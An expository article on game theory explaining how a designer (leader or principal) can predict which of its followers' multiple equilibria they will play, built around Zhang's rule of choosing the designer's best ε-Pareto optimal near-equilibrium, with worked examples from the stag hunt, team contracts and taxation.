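# Choosing among followers' equilibria: the designer's best Pareto-optimal equilibrium as a selection rule

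## Designers, followers and games with several equilibria

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each party gets depends on what the others do. Textbook games come with fixed rules, but in many real ones someone, called the designer, sets the rules first. For example, an employer writes a team's contracts, a government fixes a tax, or a mediator promises money to parties in a dispute. The people or firms who then act under the rules are the followers. Since each follower's result depends on what the other followers do, they play a game among themselves.

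The designer sets the rules of the game, but the followers decide how to play it. An equilibrium is, roughly, a pattern of behaviour in which no follower has a reason to change what they do on their own. The same rules can allow several equilibria, some much better for the designer than others, so the designer can't judge how good a set of rules is for it without assuming something about which equilibrium the followers will reach. In *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games*, Jianfeng Zhang (2024) suggested assuming that they play whichever equilibrium the designer likes best among those that are ε-Pareto optimal for the followers. Loosely, this means that no other near-equilibrium would make every follower noticeably better off.

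### The two stages

The designer moves first and commits to a policy, π, which may be a payment scheme, a contract, a tax or any other change to the followers' game. Commitment means that the followers see π before they choose and that the designer cannot revise it afterwards. Two or more followers then choose their actions simultaneously. They do not communicate, under the convention that *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (2026) follows, though real co-workers and firms often do.

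Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and they call the party that moves first the leader. Contract theorists call the leader the principal and the followers the agents.

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. Under policy $\pi$, if the followers take actions $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, follower $i$ receives $J_i(\pi, a)$ and the designer receives $J_P(\pi, a)$. The policy can affect the followers' payoffs directly, as a bonus or a fine does, and this is the only way the designer can influence their actions.

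A single follower picks its best action, and if several actions tie for best, they are all worth the same to it. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, remark that one may then reasonably expect the follower to break the tie in the designer's favour. The argument does not carry over to two followers, because a follower can get more from one equilibrium than from another.

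### Nash equilibrium and the stag hunt

The standard illustration is the stag hunt, a game whose story comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. *The Stag Hunt*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), treats the game as a small-scale model of the social contract. Two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. Either can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both of them, and half a stag is better than a hare. In the table, the first number in each cell is follower 1's payoff and the second is follower 2's.

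| | Follower 2 hunts stag | Follower 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Follower 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A profile $a^*$ is a Nash equilibrium when no single follower gains by changing only its own action:

$$J_i(\pi, a^*) \ \ge\ J_i\big(\pi, (a^*_{-i}, a_i)\big) \quad \text{for every follower } i \text{ and every action } a_i,$$

where $a^*_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everybody except $i$. One can check the four cells by hand. If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3, so neither switches. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0, so again neither does. If one hunts stag while the other hunts hare, the stag hunter has 0 and could have 3, so that profile is not an equilibrium, and the same holds with the roles reversed. The game therefore has two equilibria, and both followers prefer the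 one in which they hunt stag, by 4 to 3.

These are the equilibria in pure strategies, in which each follower chooses a single action. If the hunters may also randomise, there is a third equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of 3. The argument does not require this equilibrium, so the stag hunt below allows only pure strategies.

Nothing in the definition tells the hunters which equilibrium to play. John Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved in two pages that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium once players may randomise. His closing sentence concerns games with more than one. In a two-person zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give the players the same payoffs, but "this need not occur in general". The stag hunt is about the simplest case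 in which it does not occur. Nor does the hunters' shared preference for stag settle the matter, since a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, while a hunter who goes after stag may come home with nothing. (For these payoffs hare is the risk-dominant choice, the better one for a hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either.)

Skyrms finds the same structure in two of Hume's examples. Two men in a rowing boat move forward only if both row. Two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand can hardly do so, because each must trust all the others. A government's followers usually number closer to a thousand than to two.

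### Near-equilibria

It is often useful to relax the definition a little. An ε-equilibrium is a profile from which no single follower can gain more than ε by changing only its own action; the inequality above becomes

$$J_i(\pi, a^{\varepsilon}) \ \ge\ J_i\big(\pi, (a^{\varepsilon}_{-i}, a_i)\big) - \varepsilon .$$

In the stag hunt, when one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter could gain 3 by switching to hare, so that profile is an ε-equilibrium only if ε is at least 3. For any smaller ε, the two exact equilibria are the only ε-equilibria.

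Li and Zhang and Zhu have an example that, after a change of variables, amounts to the following. Each of two followers picks a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and both receive the product of the two numbers. If one follower picks anything above 0, the other can always gain by going higher, because there is no highest number. The only exact equilibrium is therefore the one in which both pick 0 and get 0. But if both pick 0.99, each gets 0.9801 and could gain less than 0.01 by going higher, since the payoff would stay below 0.99. For every ε > 0, there is an ε-equilibrium of this kind that pays both followers nearly 1. A designer who looked only at exact equilibria would predict that the followers get nothing.

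Li and colleagues also use ε-equilibria because an exact equilibrium may not exist, and because the set of exact equilibria can change abruptly when the designer's policy has a small error. Zhang interprets a fixed, positive ε as a degree of bounded rationality, meaning that the followers accept a decision that is good enough. The limit as ε shrinks to zero then describes followers who accept only near-optimal decisions.

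### Two meanings of "Pareto optimal"

One profile Pareto-dominates another when every follower gets at least as much from it and at least one gets more. In the stag hunt, the profile that gives each follower 4 dominates the one that gives each 3. The designer's payoff is not part of the comparison. A profile is Pareto optimal when no alternative dominates it. The definition has to specify whether the alternatives are all the outcomes of the game or only the other equilibria, which is a common source of confusion.

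The prisoner's dilemma shows how these two claims differ. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. With Skyrms's payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

| | Follower 2 cooperates | Follower 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Follower 1 defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

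Each player's payoff is one higher from defecting than from cooperating, whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Mutual defection is therefore Pareto optimal among equilibria, because there is no other equilibrium to dominate it. It is not Pareto optimal among all outcomes, since both players would get 3 instead of 2 if both cooperated. Predicting that followers will play an equilibrium that is Pareto optimal among equilibria is thus much weaker than predicting that they will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. It concerns only how followers choose among outcomes from which none of them would gain by deviating alone.

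The stag hunt is a better model for questions of selection than the prisoner's dilemma, because the outcome both players want in the stag hunt is an equilibrium and is Pareto optimal in both senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) reports that some critics complain that cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so any "problem" of reaching it would be unsolvable.

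The two senses can differ widely even when there are several equilibria to choose from. Zhang's example has two players with three actions each.

| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 0** | 100, 100 | 0, 102 | 0, 102 |
| **Action 1** | 102, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Action 2** | 102, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The equilibria are the cells with payoffs (1, 2) and (3, 1). Player 1 prefers (3, 1) and player 2 prefers (1, 2), so neither dominates the other and both are Pareto optimal among equilibria. Both are far worse for the players than (100, 100), which is not an equilibrium because either player could gain 2 by deviating. The equilibrium (3, 1) has the higher average payoff, but that average is only 2, or 2% of the average at (100, 100). If the players are willing to forgo a gain of 2, however, (100, 100) becomes an ε-equilibrium and the list of candidates changes entirely.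 The choice of ε is therefore a substantive assumption about the followers, unless one takes ε to zero.

Whether a group faces a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt can depend on the rules. Skyrms takes the prisoner's dilemma above and supposes that after each round the same two players meet again with probability 0.6. He allows each player two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each, two unconditional defectors expect 5 each, and in a mixed pair the defector expects 7 and the other 4, which makes the repeated game a stag hunt. With these payoffs, the change happens once the probability of meeting again reaches one half. A designer who can influence how often the parties meet can therefore turn a game with one bad equilibrium into a game with a good one and a bad one, but then faces the problem of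 which one the players will select.

### The designer's best and worst case

Write $\mathcal{E}(\pi)$ for the set of the followers' Nash equilibria under policy π. The designer's optimistic value is

$$\overline{V} \;=\; \sup_{\pi}\ \sup_{a \in \mathcal{E}(\pi)} J_P(\pi, a),$$

the most the designer can get if the followers always play the equilibrium it likes best. Its pessimistic value is

$$\underline{V} \;=\; \sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{a \in \mathcal{E}(\pi)} J_P(\pi, a),$$

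the most the designer can secure if they always play the one it likes least.

Sup (the least upper bound) and inf (the greatest lower bound) replace "maximum" and "minimum" because a best policy need not exist. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, show that in the pessimistic problem the designer can sometimes get arbitrarily close to the value without any policy attaining it. Zhang's versions of the formulas replace exact equilibria with ε-equilibria and let ε go to zero.

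For example, suppose a landowner may take a share of whatever the two hunters catch, up to 10%. Taking the same share of every payoff doesn't change either equilibrium. At 10% the landowner collects 0.8 if the hunters go after stag and 0.6 if they go after hare, and a lower share would collect less in either case. So the optimistic value is 0.8 and the pessimistic value is 0.6.

Neither formula depends on how the followers feel about the designer. Coniglio and colleagues stress that they do not imagine followers agreeing on the equilibrium that is best or worst for the leader; the two cases mark the ends of the range in which the leader's payoff can fall. The designer can also assign a probability to each equilibrium and treat the outcome as a random draw, as *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021) does. But the designer has to choose some rule. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium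 Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) illustrates with one leader and two followers that, without an explicit selection rule, it is ambiguous what counts as a solution to the leader's problem, and standard methods for improving the leader's decision step by step may fail.

### Where the question arises

Contracts for teams are the best-studied case. In the model of *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025), a principal promises each agent a fixed share of the reward from their joint work and keeps the rest. The value of one agent's effort depends on the efforts of the others. When efforts are complementary, so that each agent's work accomplishes more if the others work too, the agents can face something like a stag hunt, in which everyone working and everyone idling are both equilibria. Contracts usually also require that each agent expect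 at least what it could get by refusing to sign, a condition that the basic setting lacks.

Economists have dealt with multiple equilibria in different ways. In *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024), the agents play the equilibrium that maximises the principal's expected payoff. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) does the same in its main model but explicitly identifies this as an assumption. Its appendix considers worst-case selection and the requirement that the agents' equilibrium be Pareto efficient. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that a principal who judges a scheme by its worst equilibrium has to make sure it has only one equilibrium.

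Regulation has the same form whenever an authority sets charges or rewards and the firms or people under it react to one another. Coniglio and colleagues list toll-setting, network routing and security among the applications of leader-follower games. A driver's best route under a given toll depends on where the other drivers go. In security, a defender allocates guards before an attacker chooses a target. A scheme that rewards firms for disclosure can also take this form. In *Optimal incentive scheme for ESG disclosure* (2026), a principal sets rewards for environmental, social and governance reporting, and the agents respond with a Nash equilibrium.

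Zhang works mainly with mediation and taxation. His mediator has a limited budget and can promise the players extra payments, but cannot forbid any action or force anyone to pay. His government takes a flat share of all incomes and redistributes the money as it chooses, so some players can end up worse off. It usually has to base the redistribution on incomes, since people report what they earn but not all their actions.

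In both of these cases Zhang first assumes that the designer cares only about a weighted sum of the followers' payoffs, with a positive weight on each. The equilibrium that is best for such a designer is Pareto optimal among equilibria, because any equilibrium that dominated it would have a larger weighted sum. The equilibrium that is best for an employer who wants profit, or a government that wants revenue, need not be Pareto optimal for the followers.

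## Why a designer cannot count on its favourite equilibrium

An employer that wants profit, or a government that wants revenue, can still plan as if the followers will play the equilibrium it likes best. This gives the optimistic value defined above, which Li and colleagues describe as the standard formulation in work on one leader with several followers. They object that the formula lets the leader select the equilibrium, even though the followers have to play it.

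### From recommendation to compliance

The argument for the optimistic assumption is that if the designer announces a policy and recommends one of the policy's equilibria, every follower will comply, because none gains by deviating alone. The designer then gets the payoff it planned for.

The middle step is true by definition: a follower has no reason to deviate if all the others comply. But the conclusion follows only if each follower also expects the others to comply, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect that, because every other equilibrium satisfies it too. In the stag hunt, no hunter can gain by switching alone, whether everyone is hunting stag or everyone is hunting hare.

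The definition also leaves out what the followers could gain by switching together. Even if no follower can gain by switching alone, all of them may be better off at another profile, which may also be an equilibrium.

Neither gap matters when there is only one follower, because it doesn't have to guess how others will behave and loses nothing by breaking a tie in the designer's favour. A designer that doesn't want to rely on goodwill can usually remove the tie by adding a tiny bonus for the action it wants.

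A tiny bonus is much less effective when there are several followers. Suppose the landowner in the stag hunt pays each hunter 0.1 for going after stag. Hunting stag together now gives each hunter 4.1, but a hunter who switches to stag while the other stays with hare still drops from 3 to 0.1, so both hunting hare remains an equilibrium. To eliminate it, the landowner would have to promise more than 3 to anyone who hunts stag alone.

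### Expecting −2 and getting −200

Li and colleagues have an example in which the optimistic assumption is very costly. The designer chooses between two policies, 0 and 1. Two followers then each choose action 0 or action 1, and both get nothing if their actions differ. The designer's payoff is minus the sum of the followers' payoffs:

$$J_P = -(J_1 + J_2).$$

The table gives the payoffs when the followers' actions match.

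| | Followers' payoffs, policy 0 | Designer's payoff, policy 0 | Followers' payoffs, policy 1 | Designer's payoff, policy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both take action 0** | 2, 2 | −4 | 1, 1 | −2 |
| **Both take action 1** | 3, 3 | −6 | 100, 100 | −200 |

Under either policy, a follower's payoff drops to 0 if it deviates from a matching pair of actions, so both matching pairs are equilibria. Mismatched pairs are not equilibria, because either follower would gain by switching to the other's action.

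An optimistic designer compares the best equilibrium under each policy and chooses policy 1, which gives it −2, over policy 0, which gives it −4. This works only if each follower accepts a payoff of 1 when both could have 100. Li and colleagues think that the followers would obviously play the other equilibrium, which gives the designer −200. A pessimistic designer compares the worst equilibria, −6 under policy 0 and −200 under policy 1, and chooses policy 0. It then gets at least −6 as long as the followers play some equilibrium.

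Policy 1 can be the worse choice even if the designer thinks the bad equilibrium is unlikely. Suppose the designer thinks that, whichever policy it picks, the followers will both take action 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise both take action 0. It then expects $-4 - 2p$ from policy 0 and $-2 - 198p$ from policy 1. Policy 1 is better only if $p$ is below 1/98, or about 1%.

The followers can do a similar calculation. Suppose the designer has chosen policy 1 and recommended action 0, and a follower believes that the other will comply with probability $q$. Complying is worth $q$ to this follower and taking action 1 is worth $100(1-q)$, so it should comply only if $q$ is above 100/101. For both to comply, each would have to be more than 99% sure that the other will give up a possible payoff of 100.

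The problem arises because there are two followers. If a single firm owned both and received the sum of their payoffs, it would take action 1 under either policy, and the designer would choose policy 0 and get −6. The optimistic and pessimistic values would then be equal. Li and colleagues point out that this is true of zero-sum games with one follower in general, because any two actions that are equally good for the follower are also equally good for the leader. With two followers, the designer gets −2 only if they don't act as a joint owner would.

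Li and colleagues chose the example's numbers to show how large the loss can be. The example does not show how often real designers face a loss like this. The designer's interests are also directly opposed to the followers', which is unusual for an employer, but the same problem arises in contracts without such direct opposition.

### Contracts with a second equilibrium

Contract theorists were discussing the problem by 1984. Mookherjee (1984), in *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, extended a model of one agent with hidden effort to several agents. He asked when an employer should pay them independently and when it should run a tournament. He assumed that the employer only has to ensure that the actions it wants form a Nash equilibrium, and ended by discussing problems with this assumption.

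Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, illustrates Mookherjee's concern with a contract between an employer and two division managers, A and B. Each manager works or shirks. Working costs a manager 1 and shirking costs nothing. The employer can't observe effort, only whether each division succeeds or fails, and it can't make managers pay it anything. These are the probabilities of the possible results:

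| | Both fail | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both work** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **A shirks, B works** | 0.35 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| **A works, B shirks** | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Both shirk** | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The employer looks for the cheapest payment that makes A willing to work if B works. If B works, only A succeeds 10% of the time when A works and never when A shirks, so this result is the best evidence that A worked. The employer therefore pays A a bonus of $b$ for that result and nothing for any other. A expects $0.1b - 1$ from working and 0 from shirking, so $b$ has to be at least 10. By the same reasoning, B gets a bonus of 10 for succeeding alone.

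Under this contract, it is an equilibrium for both managers to work. In that equilibrium, each manager expects a bonus of 1, which exactly covers the cost of working, and the employer could not get the same effort for less even if it could observe their effort directly.

The calculation for A assumed that B works, however. If B shirks, A is the only one to succeed 15% of the time when working and 10% of the time when shirking. Working is then worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to A, and shirking is worth 1. The managers therefore face this game:

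| | B works | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| **A shirks** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

There is also an equilibrium in which both managers shirk, and both prefer it. The employer's expected total payment is 2 in either equilibrium, but each division succeeds 50% of the time when both managers shirk and 70% of the time in the other equilibrium.

The intended equilibrium is fragile. A is indifferent between working and shirking if it is certain that B will work, and prefers to shirk if there is any chance that B will shirk.

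Raising the bonus a little would break that tie, as it would with one agent, but both managers shirking would still be an equilibrium. At a bonus of 11, a manager strictly prefers to work if the other works, but should work only if at least 82% sure that the other will. Glover's remedy is to raise the bonus to 20, which makes working at least as good as shirking whatever the other manager does, but doubles the expected wage bill. If the bonus is slightly above 20, working is strictly better in every case, and the managers are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each works although both would be better off if both shirked.

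The usual condition that signing must be worth at least as much as refusing doesn't solve the problem. In Glover's example, the managers would get 0 elsewhere, which is also what they get if both work. The condition ensures they are willing to sign, but once they have signed, they can play either equilibrium.

Not every contract of this kind has a bad second equilibrium. In another of Glover's models, the divisions' results are independent, except that a common shock sometimes makes both succeed regardless of effort. The employer again pays a manager only for succeeding alone. But here a manager who works is more likely to be the only one to succeed if the colleague shirks, so working raises the manager's chance of the bonus more in that case. A bonus large enough to make a manager work when the colleague works is therefore more than large enough when the colleague shirks, and both shirking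 is not an equilibrium. In the numerical example, by contrast, working raises a manager's chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points if the colleague works, but by only 5 if the colleague shirks.

Ma (1988), in *Unique Implementation of Incentive Contracts with Many Agents*, used two examples to argue that there are typically several equilibria when the principal can't observe the agents' actions and offers them only optimal sharing rules. Two examples can't establish how often this happens in practice, but they suggest that Glover's numerical example is not a rare exception.

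Demski and Sappington (1984), in *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents*, found the same difficulty where agents hide information instead of effort. In Glover's account of their model, two risk-averse managers each privately learn whether their own production costs are low or high, and their costs tend to be similar. The employer usually wants a manager with high costs to produce less than one with low costs. A manager with low costs is therefore tempted to pretend to have high costs, produce less and have an easier time.

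To discourage this, the employer pays a manager who produces the high-cost amount less if the other manager produces the low-cost amount. That combination looks suspicious when the managers' costs tend to be similar. The employer sets the payments so that a manager with low costs is indifferent between being honest and pretending to have high costs if the other manager is honest.

Now suppose the other manager produces the high-cost amount whatever their costs are. The lower payment for a suspicious combination then never applies, so a manager with low costs does better by pretending to have high costs than by being honest. A manager with high costs also gains, because they no longer risk the lower payment. Both managers always producing the high-cost amount is therefore an equilibrium. They both prefer it to the equilibrium the employer intended, but it leaves the employer strictly worse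 off.

Demski and Sappington proposed changing the contract so that one manager does best by being honest whatever the other does. Since the managers dislike risk, this costs the employer more than the original contract. *Stopping agents from "cheating"* (1988) offers a cheaper solution, in which one manager gets extra production options and can use them to signal that the other is cheating. Either way, the employer has to change the contract, because asking the managers to play the intended equilibrium is not enough.

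### When followers have reason to comply

A recommendation can still work. Game theorists call an equilibrium focal when something makes it stand out, so that each player expects the others to play it. A public announcement can make an equilibrium focal. Zhang argues that in societies where people trust the government, or even just the media, each person may expect most others to follow an official recommendation, which makes it in that person's own interest to follow it too.

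In his three-action game from the previous section, the mediator recommends the equilibrium worth (3, 1) over the one worth (1, 2). Player 1 prefers the recommended equilibrium and player 2 prefers the other, but player 2 gets nothing if they aim for different ones. If player 2 is sure that player 1 will take one of the two equilibrium actions, it should follow the recommendation when it thinks player 1 is more than 2/3 likely to follow it. That belief is reasonable, because player 1 gains from following.

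Zhang's defence applies to a mediator who cares about the followers' combined payoffs, so its favourite equilibrium is Pareto optimal among equilibria. In any other equilibrium, at least one follower does no better, so the followers have no common reason to switch. He expects recommendations to work especially well with many players, which is hard to reconcile with Hume's example of a thousand neighbours and their meadow. Having more players probably helps when a follower needs only most of the others to comply, and hurts when a single defector can ruin the plan.

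The defence is much weaker when the designer has interests of its own. Its favourite equilibrium may then be one that all the followers would prefer to leave together, and Zhang calls the optimistic problem "problematic in practice" for this reason. The followers still learn from a recommendation what the designer wants, but they no longer have a reason to expect one another to follow it. In Li and colleagues' example, the followers know that the designer gains only what they lose, so they have good reason to distrust its advice. If they trusted the designer anyway, they might reach the equilibrium it recommends, but they would regret having trusted it. If they can talk to one another before choosing, what they say also competes with the recommendation.

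Zhang sees no corresponding problem for a designer who plans for the worst equilibrium. That designer isn't trying to get the followers to play it, so it doesn't matter whether they would be willing.

Followers may also fail to play the designer's favourite equilibrium when they all prefer it. Suppose two shops are deciding whether to join a platform. Membership is worth 10 to each if both join, but only 4 to a shop that joins alone. The platform charges each shop just under 10, expecting to collect nearly 20. If both join, both come out slightly ahead. But a shop that joins alone loses almost 6, so both staying out is an equilibrium too, and a shop worried that the other will stay out may well do the same. The platform could instead be sure of nearly 14 by charging one shop just under 4, so that it joins whatever the other does, and charging the other just under 10.

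Chan (2025), in *Weight-Ranked Divide-and-Conquer Contracts*, describes this dilemma in general terms: agents are likely to reject contracts designed for the best case when conditions are less favourable, while contracts designed for the worst case probably forgo large profits when conditions are good. He notes that Segal (1999, 2003), using the same model, derived very different contracts under the most optimistic and most pessimistic assumptions. The assumption therefore affects both which contract the designer should offer and how much it should expect to earn. Assuming that followers play only Pareto-optimal equilibria would not help the platform, because the equilibrium it hopes for is already Pareto-optimal. It would help the employer in Glover's example, where both managers are worse off when both work than when both shirk.

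Many economists and mathematicians let the principal select the equilibrium, partly because the alternative, the pessimistic problem, is much harder to analyse. Li and colleagues say that its theory is still largely open for general continuous-time models with random events and several followers, where the followers adjust their effort from moment to moment as results come in. The optimistic value is also a useful benchmark, since it is an upper limit on what the designer can get from any policy as long as the followers play an equilibrium. But a designer who adopts the policy that gives this value in the optimistic case may be adopting the worst one available, as with policy 1.

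Li and colleagues say that a leader who knows enough about the followers to predict which equilibrium they will choose should use that prediction rather than pessimistically assume the worst case. They cite the third section of Mookherjee's article for an early discussion. Zhang's Pareto selection rule is such a prediction, for a designer who knows the followers' payoffs but little about their habits or history.

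## What an ε-Pareto optimal equilibrium is

Zhang's rule is to discard the followers' near-equilibria that are not ε-Pareto optimal and then assume that the followers play whichever of the rest the designer likes best.

Fix a policy π and a number ε above zero. Let $\mathcal{E}_\varepsilon(\pi)$ be the set of the followers' ε-equilibria, or near-equilibria for short. A profile $a$ in this set is ε-Pareto optimal if the set contains no profile $\tilde a$ such that

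$$J_i(\pi, \tilde a) \ \ge\ J_i(\pi, a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every follower } i.$$

A near-equilibrium is not ε-Pareto optimal if another near-equilibrium gives every follower at least ε more. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the alternative gives one of two followers 100 more but the other only 0.05 more, the alternative does not rule out the original.

The payoffs $J_i(\pi, a)$ include whatever the policy pays or charges follower $i$, so payments can change which equilibria are ε-Pareto optimal. In the stag hunt, hunting stag together is worth 4 to each hunter and hunting hare together is worth 3. Suppose a designer promises each hunter 2 if both hunt hare. Hunting hare together is then worth 5. Both profiles are still equilibria, but for small ε the hare equilibrium is now ε-Pareto optimal instead of the stag equilibrium. Zhang leaves the payments out when measuring a mediator's performance,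 but the followers count them.

His three-action game shows how the definition works for different values of ε. Its two exact equilibria give payoffs of (1, 2) and (3, 1), while a profile that is not an equilibrium would give each player 100.

| Size of ε | Payoffs at the ε-equilibria | Payoffs at the ε-Pareto optimal ones |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (1, 2), (3, 1) |
| Exactly 1 | (1, 2), (3, 1), (0, 102), (102, 0), (0, 0) | (1, 2), (3, 1), (0, 102), (102, 0) |
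| Between 1 and 2 | The same five | All five |
| At least 2 but below 3 | The same five, (100, 100), and a second profile worth (102, 0) | (0, 102), (100, 100), and both profiles worth (102, 0) |

At ε = 2, the profile with payoffs (100, 100) becomes a near-equilibrium and rules out both exact equilibria, because it Pareto-dominates them. It does not dominate (0, 102), because moving from there to (100, 100) would lower player 2's payoff by 2.

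The profile with payoffs (0, 0) is excluded at ε = 1, because the equilibrium with payoffs (1, 2) gives both players at least 1 more. But it qualifies at ε = 1.5, because no near-equilibrium gives both players 1.5 more. So with a fixed ε of this size, the definition accepts an outcome in which both players get 0. The selection rule avoids this by letting ε go to zero.

### Why the candidates are near-equilibria

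Even a very simple game may have no exact equilibrium. Suppose each of two followers picks a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and receives the number it picked. No number is best, so the game has no exact equilibrium. But any two numbers of at least 1 − ε form an ε-equilibrium, and we can reasonably predict that each follower gets about 1.

In a problem with one decision-maker, mathematicians define the value as the least upper bound of what the decision-maker can get, whether or not any decision attains it. Zhang argues that games need a counterpart of this value. It has to be a set, since different equilibria can give the followers different payoffs.

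Feinstein, Rudloff and Zhang (2020), in *Dynamic Set Values for Nonzero Sum Games with Multiple Equilibriums*, call this counterpart the set value. They begin with the raw set value $\mathbb{V}_0$, which contains the followers' payoffs at every exact equilibrium. The set value relaxes this:

$$\mathbb{V} = \bigcap_{\varepsilon > 0} \mathbb{V}_\varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{V}_\varepsilon = \big\{\, y : |y - J(a)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for some } \varepsilon\text{-equilibrium } a \,\big\}.$$

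Here $y$ is a list of payoffs, one for each follower. It belongs to the set value if, for every ε > 0, some ε-equilibrium gives the followers payoffs within ε of $y$. In the game just described, the raw set value is empty and the set value contains only (1, 1).

The two sets can also differ when an exact equilibrium exists. In the earlier game, the followers pick numbers $x$ and $y$ below 1 and both receive the product $p = xy$. In an ε-equilibrium neither $x$ nor $y$ can exceed $p + \varepsilon$, so $p$ is at most $(p + \varepsilon)^2$. When ε is small, $p$ must therefore be close to 0 or close to 1. The raw set value is therefore {(0, 0)}, while the set value is {(0, 0), (1, 1)}. For small ε, the ε-Pareto optimal profiles are those with $p$ of at least 1 − ε, which excludes the game's only exact equilibrium, $x = y = 0$.

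Li and colleagues use a version of this game to show how much the designer can lose. The designer picks a number $a_0$ of at least 0 and receives $4a_0 - a_0^2 - 2pa_0$. If it considers only the exact equilibrium, where $p$ is 0, its best choice is 2 and it expects a payoff of 4. But if the followers reach a near-equilibrium with $p$ close to 1, choosing 2 gives it a payoff close to 0. Choosing 1 would have given it a payoff above 1 whatever the followers did.

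The set value is also better behaved mathematically than the raw set value. Feinstein and colleagues show that, with bounded payoffs, it is closed and bounded, and it is non-empty whenever ε-equilibria exist for every ε. With a single follower, it contains exactly one point, the ordinary value of that follower's problem, whereas the raw set value can be empty. In their continuous-time model, they could not prove that the raw set value is measurable, a technical condition needed for working with random events, so they used near-equilibria. The set value is also more stable than the raw one under small changes in the game.

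An ε-equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two followers each show heads or tails. Follower 1 wins 1 from follower 2 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. Whatever they show, the loser could gain 2 by switching, so without randomisation there is no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 2, and nothing to test for Pareto optimality. Zhang assumes that the set value is not empty. He suggests giving the mediator a value of zero if it is empty, arguing that "a bad equilibrium is still better than chaos".

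A mediator who maximises a weighted sum of the followers' payoffs can find its optimistic value from the set value alone, but an employer usually can't, because two action profiles that give the workers the same payoffs may yield very different profits. The definition of ε-Pareto optimality therefore selects action profiles, not just lists of payoffs.

### Why only equilibria count as alternatives

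A near-equilibrium is excluded only if another near-equilibrium is better for everyone. A profile that is not a near-equilibrium cannot exclude it, even if that profile would be better for everyone. Feinstein and colleagues likewise compare exact equilibria only with each other, and they reserve the name "strong Pareto equilibrium" for an equilibrium that is Pareto optimal among all outcomes.

Two of their games show what the stronger requirement would do. The numbers are costs, so the players want them to be low.

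| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both take action 0** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Only player 1 takes action 1** | 0, 4 | 5, 5 |
| **Only player 2 takes action 1** | 4, 0 | 5, 5 |
| **Both take action 1** | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 3 at the only equilibrium, though both could lose only 1. The game therefore has no strong Pareto equilibrium, and a rule that required one would give no prediction in any prisoner's dilemma.

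The followers' behaviour is another reason to compare equilibria only with one another. If the followers move together to a better equilibrium, none of them gains by leaving it, but at least one would gain by leaving a profile that is not an equilibrium. Feinstein and colleagues point out that a dictator who wants such a profile has to enforce it with penalties or regulation, which adds to the burden on society.

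Followers who can sign binding contracts, or who meet repeatedly, may be able to sustain more than this. But they are then playing a different game with its own equilibria, and the test should be applied to that game. A more serious limitation is that the definition covers only changes that benefit every follower. With three followers, two might gain at the third's expense by changing their actions together. The original equilibrium could still be Pareto optimal, even though it is unlikely to last if those two can talk.

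The ε-Pareto test compares profiles under one policy, so it doesn't show whether the followers would prefer another policy. In the second game, every outcome costs both players more than in the first, as if a designer had added a charge to each one. Yet the players are better off, because the only equilibrium is now for both to take action 0, at a cost of 2 each instead of 3.

### Why there is a margin

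Without a margin, every equilibrium might fail the test. Suppose two followers each name a whole number from 1 upwards. If both name $k$, each gets $1 - 1/k$, and if their numbers differ, both get nothing. Every matching pair is an equilibrium, but both followers would get more if they both named $k + 1$ instead of $k$, so none of these equilibria is Pareto optimal in the ordinary sense.

With a margin of 0.01, every matching pair from 100 upwards is ε-Pareto optimal, because naming 100 together gives each follower 0.99 and no pair gives them 1.

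More generally, an ε-Pareto optimal profile exists whenever ε-equilibria exist and payoffs are bounded. If an ε-equilibrium is not ε-Pareto optimal, we can move to another ε-equilibrium that gives every follower at least ε more, and repeat until we reach one that is ε-Pareto optimal. This process must end because, if follower 1 starts with $J_1$ and can never get more than $M$, there can be at most $(M - J_1)/\varepsilon$ moves.

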